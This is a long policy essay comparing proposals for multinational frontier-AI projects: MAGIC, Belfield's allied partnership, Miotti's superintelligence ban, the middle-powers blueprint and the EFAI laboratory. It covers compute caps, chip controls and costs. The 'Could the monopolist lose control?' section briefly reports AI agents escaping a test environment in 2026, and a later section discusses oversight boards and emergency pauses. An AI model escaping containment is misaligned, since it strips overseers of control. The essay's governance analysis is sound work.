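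The United States would have to want partners. MacAskill lists reasons it might, such as shared costs, foreign talent and secure supplies of chips. He also thinks allies could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines. Forethought argues that this gives them more leverage than they had over satellites, for which the United States needed no foreign technology. But leaving Taiwan out of the founding group gives up some of that leverage. MacAskill admits that many of the threats look unlikely today, but he expects attitudes to change if leaders come to believe AGI is near. By then there might be no time to negotiate. Intelsat took two years to negotiate, which was quick for a treaty, and open-weight models now catch up with the leading models in well under a year.

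Regulated private companies are the alternative that gives MacAskill the most doubt. A single project could reduce racing between companies and get better protection from government security agencies, but it could also abuse its power and innovate less. Hadshar and her colleague Tom Davidson examined this trade-off in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively opposed centralising. They found that one project would be easier to defend, with fewer systems to protect and more money for security, but would attract more determined attacks. China might respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the model's weights. Competing companies can expose each other's failings and have to sell their best models to stay in business, whereas a monopoly can keep its best model to itself.

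Hadshar and Davidson asked what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. The switches and the split key are MacAskill's attempt at an answer. They are better than a promise, but they don't settle the matter because they protect a running model poorly. In a 2026 interview summarised by Forethought, Hadshar discussed treating AGI as commercial infrastructure, like a satellite network, rather than as a weapon or a science project. This approach suits a project that sells access widely better than one that exists because the technology is too dangerous for competition.

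MacAskill has become less sure of the proposal. He writes in the footnotes to his note that he now expects a milder acceleration from AI improving its own software, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what people want. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly. He still tentatively prefers an international project to the other feasible options, but he does not plan to work on the idea further.

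A project under the United Nations would have the strongest claim to speak for the world and the best chance of including China. MacAskill rejects it mainly because he thinks governments would never agree to it, and the failure of the Baruch Plan supports his doubts. A UN project would also require more concessions to authoritarian states, and the Security Council could paralyse it. But MacAskill's own plan offers China little it would want. China could join on terms set mainly by the United States, stay outside and give up unapproved frontier training to keep its trade in AI products, or keep training and lose that trade. It joined Intelsat only after the Americans had lost their majority there, and it could wait because a late start in satellite telephony did it little harm. Waiting would do it much more harm with AGI, so it would probably accept the loss of trade and keep building its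 own.

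## MAGIC and the US-led allied partnership

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is a proposed international laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed it in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, three months after Ho and colleagues published their idea. MAGIC's monopoly would have no end date, unlike MacAskill's. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a looser arrangement in which the United States and its allies would run a joint project and control who else could buy advanced chips. The project's monopoly would grow gradually as it bought up the best chips.

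### One laboratory under a worldwide moratorium

Hausenloy and colleagues doubt that testing finished models is enough. A model's abilities can grow quickly during training, so they want overseers who watch the whole process and can stop it. They think this requires all advanced training to happen in one place.

MAGIC's first feature, exclusivity, depends on a cap on computing power. Nobody outside MAGIC could use more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a model. Member states would order the cloud companies that rent out computing power to block larger training runs. These companies already track how much each customer uses. The members would check each other's enforcement. Later they would keep a directory of advanced chips, and deny chips, chip designs and chipmaking machines to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

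MAGIC's limit was low even in 2023. Belfield estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, 20 times the limit, to train GPT-4, its leading model that year. MacAskill's limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

MAGIC would also focus on safety. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs with known limits on their abilities. They would build stronger models only after proving the weaker ones safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet for such designs. They also warn that success could be dangerous, because a method that gets GPT-4's abilities out of a smaller model might make the largest models much stronger. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with member states.

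For security, the laboratory would stay off the internet and divide its work so that few scientists saw all of it. Staff would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, risk prison for disclosing secrets, and promise not to do similar work after leaving. Such a promise would have done little to stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, whose government wanted what he knew. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a host, partly because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

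Finally, MAGIC would be collective. Any country could join and share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries from AI built for single tasks, such as finding medicines. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. If general-purpose systems later proved safe enough to use, members would also share the profits. Every member would take part in the moratorium, but only selected researchers would do the most sensitive work.

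Sharing discoveries is an unusually safe form of access, because a country that receives a drug's formula cannot use it to copy the model that found the drug. But members could not put their own questions to the model and would depend on MAGIC to choose which problems to work on. MAGIC would also have to withhold some discoveries, such as weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately did not address whether governments would agree to a moratorium or what laws would enforce it. They imagined the United States and a few other countries starting with national moratoriums and building a treaty on them. They also gave no voting rule or formula for dividing the profits. The missing voting rule is the more serious gap, since MAGIC's members would decide how far the whole world's AI could advance.

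In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) added an emergency system for halting a training run or withdrawing a model. Governments would hold regular drills, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. He also wanted MAGIC to set and revise the cap on everyone else, which would let it decide the extent of its own monopoly. He hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of Britain's AI summit in November 2023, but they did not.

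### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield's plan begins with national regulation. Companies would have to report large training runs, protect them from theft, let auditors check their data centres and pass safety tests before releasing a model. An international AI agency, modelled on the IAEA, would turn these national rules into common standards and check that countries followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. The United States and its allies would then use these chips in a joint project with companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

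The Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows nuclear exports only to countries that comply with IAEA safeguards. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 companies make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters jointly restrict, while many steps in making advanced chips each depend on a single company. A country also cannot rely on stockpiled chips for long, because newer ones soon make them obsolete.

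A registry would record who owned each chip, and the chips could help prove where they were. An inspector's computer would send a chip a coded question and time the answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a late answer would suggest that the chip was farther away than its owner claimed. A chip moved from Europe to China would answer tens of milliseconds late, which is easier to measure than the few microseconds Belfield expects. Another feature would prevent chips from starting a large training run until several parties had approved it.

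All four parts of the plan depend on chips. Companies and countries would accept regulation and inspection largely because they wanted to buy chips. If they could get good enough chips elsewhere, or needed fewer, they would have less reason to cooperate with any part of the plan. Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if frontier AI stopped requiring enormous amounts of hardware.

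The regulatory part has already weakened in the United States. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in January 2025 the government revoked the executive order that had required companies to report their largest training runs.

### What allies and outsiders would get

The United States would make the decisions in the joint project. Belfield thinks consensus or voting could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects allies to be content with being notified and consulted, and with the freedom to leave. The data centres would be on American soil, and American security agencies would guard them. His model is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which allies helped pay for the F-35 and those in higher tiers got more of the technology and earlier access to the planes.

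Allies could query the joint project's model from abroad, or licensed organisations in each member country could receive the weights. Sharing the weights would make allies more independent but would also make the weights easier to steal, so Belfield wants the international agency to monitor these organisations, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear fuel.

Countries outside the project could still buy advanced chips if the agency approved of their regulation. They might also get help with training and computing for peaceful uses. Countries without approval could not import large quantities of advanced chips until they complied. China would stay outside the project and probably the agency too, although it might receive edited risk assessments to reassure it. Belfield leaves the bargaining power of poorer countries for further research.

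The offer to approved outsiders might not last. If the project went well, manufacturers would sell their best chips to it first, or even exclusively, and the project would pass them on to its members after training. A country such as the United Arab Emirates could then follow every rule and be unable to buy the newest chips. This would undermine the deal, in which outsiders accept restraint in return for access, and give them a good reason to look for another supplier.

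### Why governments might agree

Belfield gives governments several reasons to accept his plan. They already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and they would not want another country to attract AI companies with lax rules, as tax havens attract money. The main chipmaking countries already cooperate with American export controls. Governments could also introduce the plan in stages, each useful even if the next never came.

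Like MacAskill, Belfield thinks shared costs and the supply of chips would give the United States reasons to include allies. He adds that excluded allies could threaten to start their own project, but he doubts they would carry out the threat, because allies in East Asia depend on American military protection.

The US-led partnership has a stronger political case than MAGIC because it starts from controls that already exist. But Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, while open-weight models follow the frontier within months. Allies may also want more than consultation after losing access to Mythos 5.

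### Does a monopoly solve the problem?

Ho and colleagues' Collaborative would have to keep up with rivals and share its AI widely enough to reassure its members. A monopolist would have no rivals, so it could work slowly, share discoveries instead of models, and still have the most powerful AI in the world. Belfield makes a weaker version of this argument, that a clear lead gives the allied project time for safety and security.

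The argument works only if the monopoly is real. Belfield's proposal would leave China as a rival, and MacAskill's might too. MAGIC's moratorium would cover everyone who signed, but it would restrict only training, so people could keep using models they had already downloaded. If MAGIC started cautiously, with models like GPT-4, they would now be weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its members could run themselves. If it started at today's frontier instead, it would break its own rule against moving to stronger models before proving weaker ones safe.

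Like MacAskill's limit, MAGIC's cap would have to keep falling as training methods improved. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. A cap of 10²⁴ calculations in 2023 would have to fall to 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁶, or about 1.4 × 10²¹, by 2029 to block equally capable models. That is less than OpenAI used in 2019 for GPT-2, which Belfield estimates cost about $50,000 to train, so inspectors would be looking for projects that a university department could afford.

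Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a cap may become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper. A monopoly could therefore postpone the conflict between power and spread for some years but not remove it. The delay might still be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control stronger systems.

### Could the monopolist lose control?

An international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI could lose control of it, just as a company could. In 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment, and the laboratory could make the same kind of mistake. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites AI misbehaviour in laboratories and in ordinary use as evidence that today's training methods do not produce agents that people could trust with great power.

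Critics of MAGIC's exemption add that the reason for the cap applies to MAGIC too. If nobody knows how to control the result of training above the cap, such training is dangerous whoever does it. But if MAGIC can do it safely, governments will ask why they aren't allowed to do it themselves.

MAGIC's defenders can reply that it would have more time than a company and could stop without losing to a competitor. This is a real advantage, but MAGIC would still need a way to judge when it is safe to continue. Miotti wrote in 2023 that experts did not know how to show that an advanced system was safe. If that remained true and MAGIC followed its own rules, it would never build a model stronger than those it started with. It would be a safety laboratory attached to a ban, and members who had joined for the profits might press it to accept weaker proof of safety.

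### Concentrated power and safeguards inside the project

Under both proposals, a single project could abuse its power, a danger Forethought also sees in MacAskill's plan. Belfield argues that rising costs have already limited frontier training to a handful of companies, so his plan would reduce perhaps four projects to one. But that reduction matters a great deal, because a customer or employee who distrusts one company can now go to another. He also wants Congress and the courts to supervise the project, which might protect Americans, but they would owe much less to the allies.

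Most of the seven safeguards that Hastings-Woodhouse designed for an American government project would also suit an international one. The most important is a board of technical experts with the legal power to block a new training run or stop the project from giving a model more permissions. Auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

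Technical staff would report to the board at regular intervals, whenever they increased training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. They would have to report an ability well before it became dangerous enough to stop the work. Staff and leaders could each call an emergency pause. The project would need evidence of safety before starting each new stage.

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American system set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Project staff who objected to a decision could also stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case, and the project would have to resolve the complaint.

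The other safeguards are for the longer term. One unit would prepare for crises such as the theft of the weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. Another would develop ways to verify international limits on AI. The board would also decide how much of its research the project could delegate to AI.

These measures would be most useful against mistakes and concealment. They would do less to stop a government determined to misuse the project, because Congress could take back the powers it had given the board. A treaty could make the board harder to abolish, but the member states would have to agree on who appointed it. An international project would also have to stop staff from using the complaints system to pass secrets to their own governments.

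*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* builds on MAGIC but tries to avoid relying on one body's restraint. It combines an international organisation that controls computing power with deterrence by states, which threaten to disable dangerous AI projects. This would give states a check that the organisation could not take away. But a state might mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one, sabotage it and start a conflict.

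### The temptation to cheat

The better a moratorium works, the more a cheat can gain, because everyone else has stopped. In 2023, Miotti proposed denying advanced chips to countries that stayed out and pressuring them with sanctions. Belfield would rely on his registry and inspections.

How well such controls work depends on the size of the training run. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, can do about 400 trillion useful calculations per second during training. Three hundred of them would reach MAGIC's cap in a little over three months. They would draw about 210 kilowatts, not counting cooling and other equipment, and would fit in an ordinary building. A run at MacAskill's limit would need 300,000 of these chips for the same time, draw 210 megawatts, and be much harder to hide.

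A compute cap high enough for satellites to help enforce may be too high to prevent dangerous models. A lower cap would require inspectors to find a few hundred chips among the millions sold. Registering every new chip would help, but violators could use chips bought before the registry began.

A powerful outsider might also respond openly. Belfield writes that a rival which expects to lose the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten to escalate, for instance with cyberattacks or military strikes. He argues that including allies would make the project less frightening, because the United States could hardly persuade all of them to support a surprise attack. But under his plan, the United States would not need their permission to attack. China would have more reason to feel reassured if allies could stop a training run. The chips that need several parties' approval could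 give allies that power, though Belfield suggests them mainly to prevent smuggling. Even then, a finished model could still be used without approval.

### Both proposals against the five tests

The allied project would pass the capability test if members paid for frontier training runs. MAGIC would pass only if it started near today's frontier or if governments could remove the stronger models already in use.

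MAGIC's open membership would give it a broader claim to authority than Belfield's allied project, but that claim would be hard to sustain without an agreed way to make decisions. Belfield ranks an allied project above a private or purely American one for legitimacy, but below both for feasibility. These are his own judgements, and allies with no vote might rate the project's legitimacy lower.

Containment would be strictest at MAGIC, where members would receive discoveries but most would never see the model. Belfield's project could match this only by keeping the weights in the United States, which would leave allies dependent on the US for access.

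MAGIC would be a tempting target because whoever seized its only site would control the world's only advanced AI laboratory. Singapore might not want to seize it, but could not stop a great power from doing so. The 1946 consultants' plan spread plants among rivals for this reason. Hausenloy and colleagues allow for a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which could restore some of the balance between rivals but would give MAGIC more sites to guard. In Belfield's plan, the United States would already have the data centres and the final say. Allies could respond to abuse by withholding chips and chipmaking machines, but the United States would still have the current model.

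### Miotti's call for a ban

Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. An earlier plan from his campaign, *A Narrow Path*, aimed to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while countries built international institutions and learned to keep powerful AI under human control. Readers discussing that plan mentioned a joint project called GUARD and a ban on its competitors.

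*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, June 2026) called for an American ban followed by an international one. Member countries would verify that nobody was building superintelligence, and deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Miotti repeated the call for a ban on 23 September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. He runs ControlAI, whose campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, also makes prohibition its central demand.

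The idea has appeared in bills in the United States and Britain, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). American lawmakers introduced a bill for a permanent ban and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence on the day Miotti's September article appeared, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

Miotti's June essay mentions no exempt laboratory. He writes that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, developing a technology that could overpower every government. That reasoning is a strong argument against MAGIC building superintelligence, although he does not reject MAGIC by name. A joint laboratory could still work on less powerful systems.

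If superintelligence were banned without exceptions, no one would have to explain why one laboratory may do what is too dangerous for everyone else. The ban would also be narrower than MAGIC's moratorium, because companies could keep training models far above 10²⁴ calculations as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. Governments would still have to decide who controlled those models, including ones that can already break into computer networks.

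## Middle powers together: a blueprint and a European laboratory

A group of middle-sized countries could also try to build frontier AI without the United States. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) call such countries "AI bridge powers". These countries have researchers, data and computing power, but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. The blueprint's 29 signatories include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. Seven European governments have since launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which pools resources similarly but has a different goal.

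### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues think a country without its own frontier model has two bad options. It can rely on American or Chinese systems, whose suppliers could copy its sensitive data, worsen its terms of trade or cut it off. The suppliers' choices about how a model behaves would also carry over into every application built on it. Or the country can limit its use of foreign AI and fall behind in industry, science and war. Governments need to be especially careful because citizens cannot opt out of a tax office or health service that runs on a foreign model, whereas a company can change its supplier.

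The danger of dependency is real, since Washington cut off every foreign user of Mythos 5 seven months after the blueprint came out. In September 2026 a group of European economists, politicians and AI experts warned that the EU could become irrevocably dependent on a handful of foreign governments and individuals, according to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). Their strategy, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), received no funding from companies or EU institutions, though not every contributor endorses all of it.

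But a country can also mix its sources, for instance by using closed foreign models for ordinary work and running open-weight models itself for sensitive work. Abecassis and colleagues reply that some open models have restrictive licences (Meta's Llama rules out most military uses), and that security agencies will press for an end to open releases once the models become dangerous enough. That prediction has not come true so far, since Moonshot published a model that matched Mythos 5 at simulated network attacks. If the releases stopped, a country would keep the models it had already downloaded and fall behind gradually.

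The partnership would not end dependency either, because it would need American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes. Depending on chips is safer than depending on a model, because a chip keeps working after its maker's government bans further sales. That advantage would disappear if manufacturers adopted the chips Belfield describes, which cannot start a large training run until several parties approve it.

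### The cost of reaching the frontier

The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so countries that train one together can divide the largest expense. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so a small country pays little for that part.

Abecassis and colleagues project these costs for the most expensive training run and the most expensive computing cluster in each year:

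| Year | Training run | Computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The 2025 figures are estimates for two models from Elon Musk's company xAI, Grok 4 for the training run and Grok 3 for the cluster. The other figures assume that costs keep growing at their past rates of 2.4 times a year for runs and 1.9 times a year for clusters.

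If seven countries split the cost of the training run projected for 2027, each would pay about $400 million, which any of the larger ones could afford. But a laboratory also has to pay for staff, experiments, failed runs and the next model. The projections may also be too low. Anthropic's chief executive expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. If costs kept growing at the blueprint's rate, the leading run of 2030 would cost about $38 billion, while MacAskill expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Middle powers could share a bill of $38 billion, but they probably couldn't afford $1 trillion.

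They also have far less computing power than the United States or China. The blueprint estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000 and the other six members of the G7 only 79,000 between them. These numbers come from Epoch AI's list of known clusters, so they are more reliable as proportions than as totals. At roughly $30,000 per installed chip, the $3 billion cluster used for Grok 3 had about 100,000 H100s, more than the six countries' combined total on the list.

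Abecassis and colleagues expected Europe's share of the chips to grow quickly. Jupiter, a German supercomputer, already had 24,000, and they hoped for five "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 specialised chips, by 2027. That date now looks unrealistic, because the EU opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories only on 30 July 2026. Loupia (2026), in *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d'euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*, reports that 18 member states back the plan, which aims to raise over €30 billion. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, counts only about €1 billion as committed and notes that the chips would still be American.

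Pooling has begun to reach beyond Europe. Canada has obtained access to Jupiter and the EU's other supercomputers for its researchers and start-ups. Even together, Europe and Canada do not match the giant American data centres, according to *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026).

The partnership could link data centres in several countries to train one model. Abecassis and colleagues concede that chips in one place would perform somewhat better. Security is a bigger problem, because Thiergart and colleagues' draft rules may make training across distant sites infeasible. The partners might have to choose between using all their computers and guarding the model's weights properly.

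### Would the researchers come home?

Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. They suggest that the partnership could "call home" many of them with good salaries, plenty of computing power and a public purpose. Top researchers matter a great deal. According to the blueprint, Meta had chips and data but struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked such talent.

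The figure of 87 is a poor guide to who would move, though. It includes, for example, anyone who left Canada or France decades ago and has worked in California ever since. Citation counts also reflect influential older papers more than recent experience training very large models, which few people outside the leading companies have.

The blueprint makes a more modest argument about data. Most training text is already public, but companies pay experts a lot to write and check specialised examples, and the partners could share that cost. Hospitals and industrial firms in member countries might also lend data they would not give to a foreign company.

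### Who would hold the model?

The blueprint leaves the founding members to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally and give members access, release them openly, or combine these approaches. It assumes licensing only as an illustration.

This decision matters more for proliferation than any other in the plan. The partnership could cut off a member that misused the models if it ran them centrally, but it could not take back copies it had licensed or released openly.

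Abecassis and colleagues expect a multinational project to spread its technology more widely than a single country would. A single government can restrict access when that suits it, but members with different interests will find it harder to agree to withhold a model from everyone else. One member might want to sell to a trading partner that another distrusts. Abecassis and colleagues count the wider spread as a benefit, but it is also a reason to expect proliferation, because the same disagreement could make it harder to withhold a dangerous model.

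Whether members' differing interests would make it harder to withhold a model depends on the voting rule. Urenco's three governments also had different interests, but each could veto a transfer of centrifuge technology, so disagreement blocked transfers. If the partnership likewise needed every member's consent to release a model, differing interests would make release harder. They would make withholding harder only if members could share the model on their own, or if the partnership had to vote to keep it secret.

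Abecassis and colleagues want quick decisions and warn against long searches for consensus. That is sensible for hiring staff or starting an experiment, but a slower decision process would be safer for releasing model weights.

No voting rule would protect the partnership's methods. Abecassis and colleagues observe that leading laboratories rely more on trade secrets than on patents. They want an agreement on sharing the secrets that members develop together, and they suggest that members regularly share research findings. The methods would then be only as safe as the least careful member's laboratory, as Urenco's were.

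### CERN, Airbus and the speed of AI

The blueprint names CERN and Airbus as precedents, which suggest different kinds of institution. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its members contribute roughly in proportion to national income and share machines that none would build alone. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy* mentions the think tank's proposal for a "CERN for AI" and connects it with Europe's lack of trustworthy AI of its own.

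CERN is a good model for sharing costs but a poor one for controlling dangerous technology. Its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. It can publish particle measurements without helping anyone attack a power grid, but a laboratory for general-purpose AI can't separate peaceful from military results as easily.

Airbus, which France and West Germany set up in 1970, is a closer match for the blueprint. It makes a product, competes with an American leader and keeps its designs to itself. It also shows that a newcomer can start with foreign parts, since its first airliner had American engines. But Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. It could take that long because airliners stay in production for decades, whereas a frontier model is out of date within months. Abecassis and colleagues accept that AI would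 need a faster version of these precedents.

### What seven governments launched

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched EFAI with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes EFAI as an open, non-profit research laboratory for projects "too long-term for private venture capital alone" and too demanding for universities.

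EFAI is to start with more than €1 billion. Its founding private partners have initially committed €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl, and the American chip company AMD. The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public computers.

The laboratory is to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), an EU legal form that lets three or more member states set up a joint body that others can join later. The Commission has promised to speed up its approval. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, work should begin in the second quarter of 2027. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that, two days before the launch, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to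 catch up with the United States and China. If both timelines hold, EFAI would have about a year at most between starting work and the end of that period.

EFAI's stated aim is to go beyond large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives models of the physical world as an example. These models learn to predict what will happen in a scene, such as where a pushed cup will land, rather than which word comes next. EFAI's founders also hope the work will keep researchers in Europe and lead to new companies.

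*AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal* (Hart, 2026) reports that AMD won a €387.8 million contract in August for LUMI-AI, a European supercomputer in Finland that will run only on AMD chips. New methods that the laboratory developed on those chips could help the company compete with Nvidia. This gives AMD a good commercial reason to keep funding the laboratory, but it also gives an American supplier an interest in the research choices of a laboratory meant to make Europe more independent.

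Europe is also dividing its effort. In November the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, which links centres in 17 countries, won a Commission competition to pilot a virtual research institute (Nauka w Polsce, *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie*, 2026). Piotr Sankowski, who heads one of its partners, the Polish institute IDEAS, also sits on EFAI's advisory committee (Benchmark.pl, *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom*, 2026). On the day EFAI launched, eight companies including Airbus, BMW and the French developer Mistral AI made a separate pledge to speed up AI development (Euronews, *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit*, 2026). Shared advisers may help the two laboratories avoid duplicating work, but the laboratories will still compete for the same researchers.

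### What 100 million GPU-hours can do

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours a year equal about 11,400 chips running without pause. How much work those chips do depends on their type. Jupiter's are of the same generation as the H100, which makes the H100 a reasonable assumption. At 400 trillion useful calculations per second, one year's allowance comes to:

100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ calculations

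Belfield estimates that this is about seven times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. All five years together would provide 7.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, which is below MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ for a single model trained outside his project.

Frontier training runs have grown a lot since GPT-4. If an hour on an H100 costs about $2, EFAI's allowance is worth $200 million a year. Training Grok 4 in 2025 cost more than twice that amount, and the leading run that the blueprint projects for 2027, when EFAI is due to start, would cost 14 times that amount. EFAI also could not use all its hours on one run, because it would need most of them for experiments.

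EFAI is also small compared with large clusters. Its 11,400 chips are about half as many as Jupiter has and a ninth as many as planned for one gigafactory. The blueprint projects that the leading cluster of 2026 will cost $5.7 billion, which would buy about 190,000 H100s, nearly 17 times EFAI's total. The real gap is probably wider, because a company spending that money today would buy newer chips that do more work per dollar.

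EFAI may get newer chips too, since Finland is one of its founders and LUMI-AI should be running by the second half of 2027. If every hour came from a chip four times as fast as an H100, EFAI would have the equivalent of about 46,000 H100s, enough for a run the size of Grok 4's each year with some time left for experiments. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so EFAI would be matching a run about two years old.

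EFAI's private funding is also modest by the industry's standards. Its founding private partners have together pledged €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year, and EFAI's whole first billion would keep CERN running for about a year. Euronews' *Nvidia rival AMD bets $8.2bn on the 'godmother of AI'* (2026) reports that in September AMD alone bet $8.2 billion on the virtual worlds of the researcher Fei-Fei Li. That is many times the partners' total pledge, for work close to one of EFAI's own subjects.

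### Could a new method matter more than scale?

EFAI cannot compete on size, so the case for it depends on new methods. Abecassis and colleagues make the same argument for their own partnership, pointing out that adding chips and data is not guaranteed to bring further gains and that better reasoning may require a different approach. DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with clever designs and less money. A public project can also pursue reliability or follow an idea for years, because it doesn't need quick sales.

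The history of AI gives this argument some support. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design on which nearly all large language models rely. They trained their best version on eight chips in three and a half days, or about 670 GPU-hours. EFAI's yearly allowance would cover almost 150,000 such runs. If there is another idea as important as the transformer, EFAI probably has enough computing power to find it.

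But Google did not keep the benefit. OpenAI read the paper, built much larger transformers and became Google's main rival. A sceptic can reasonably expect the same to happen to EFAI, because American and Chinese companies could test its best ideas within days on clusters many times larger. Small experiments can also mislead. Many methods that work in a small model stop helping in a large one, so a laboratory that cannot afford large runs has to leave the decisive test to somebody else.

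DeepSeek and Mistral are weaker examples than they seem because, by the blueprint's own account, their performance was still below the frontier. The leading companies are also looking for new methods, and they have the strongest AI to help them. Abecassis and colleagues expect the gap to widen if AI becomes as good at AI research as the best human experts.

So EFAI has a fair chance of finding something important but is unlikely to be the first to turn it into a frontier model. That could be good for science and for European companies, but it would give the seven governments little say in how anyone used the discovery.

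### Open science and dangerous results

Nobody can take back a published method or published weights. If EFAI published a way to train a given model with a tenth of the computing power, anyone who read the paper would need only a tenth of the hardware. MacAskill's limit would then have to fall to 10²⁶ calculations, which is less than EFAI's own yearly allowance.

Open publication is therefore incompatible with keeping a frontier capability under exclusive control. The laboratory could still publish a good deal of useful research, including tests for dangerous behaviour and small models that add little to what people can already download. Europe also loses less by publishing than one might expect, because a paper never contains everything its writers know, and companies near the laboratory could hire people who know the rest.

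The hard cases are methods whose danger is unclear when researchers write them up. The transformer, for example, first looked like a better way to translate between English and German. EFAI could send a paper to reviewers outside the team whenever a result sharply cut the cost of training or unexpectedly improved a skill such as hacking. It could then publish the finding but delay the code, or warn other governments before publishing. It would need to set these rules before its first important discovery, because researchers who had joined for the sake of openness would be most reluctant to accept them once that discovery was made.

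Military work needs a more closed institution. France and four partners announced a joint AI defence centre in November 2026. Partners in such a centre can safely share test results and ways of defending networks, but if they share model weights or battlefield data, each partner depends on the others' security. Keeping the centre separate from EFAI would make it easier for EFAI to publish. The separation would be imperfect, because the centre and every other military could still use anything EFAI published.

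### The partnership and EFAI against the five tests

The partnership in the blueprint would pass the capability test only if its members spent many billions of dollars and kept spending. It could then either increase or reduce stability. Allies with their own frontier model would have less to fear from a cut-off, and could bargain with Washington and Beijing over common rules. But Abecassis and colleagues expect the partnership to strengthen its members' military capabilities, so China and perhaps the United States might see another competitor close behind them. EFAI is too small to change how any major power behaves, unless it discovers a method that changes what everyone can build.

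Under the blueprint, no member would dominate by default, which is an advantage over MacAskill's and Belfield's plans, where the United States would. But the blueprint has no voting rule, and countries as different as India, South Korea and France would struggle to agree on one. EFAI has an easier start because its seven founders already share EU courts and law. That gives it a good claim to spend European public money, but no claim to decide what the rest of the world may do with AI.

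The partnership's ability to contain its AI would depend on whether it chose central access or licensed copies. EFAI is designed to spread what it learns, so it would be unfair to judge it by how well it keeps secrets. But it could not become a Frontier AI Collaborative without giving up much of its openness.

Access is the strongest part of both projects. Under the blueprint, members would have guaranteed, cheap use of the models, which neither Mythos's foreign users nor the allies in Belfield's plan could count on. EFAI's published results would be open to people in countries that contributed nothing, and no government could withdraw them later.

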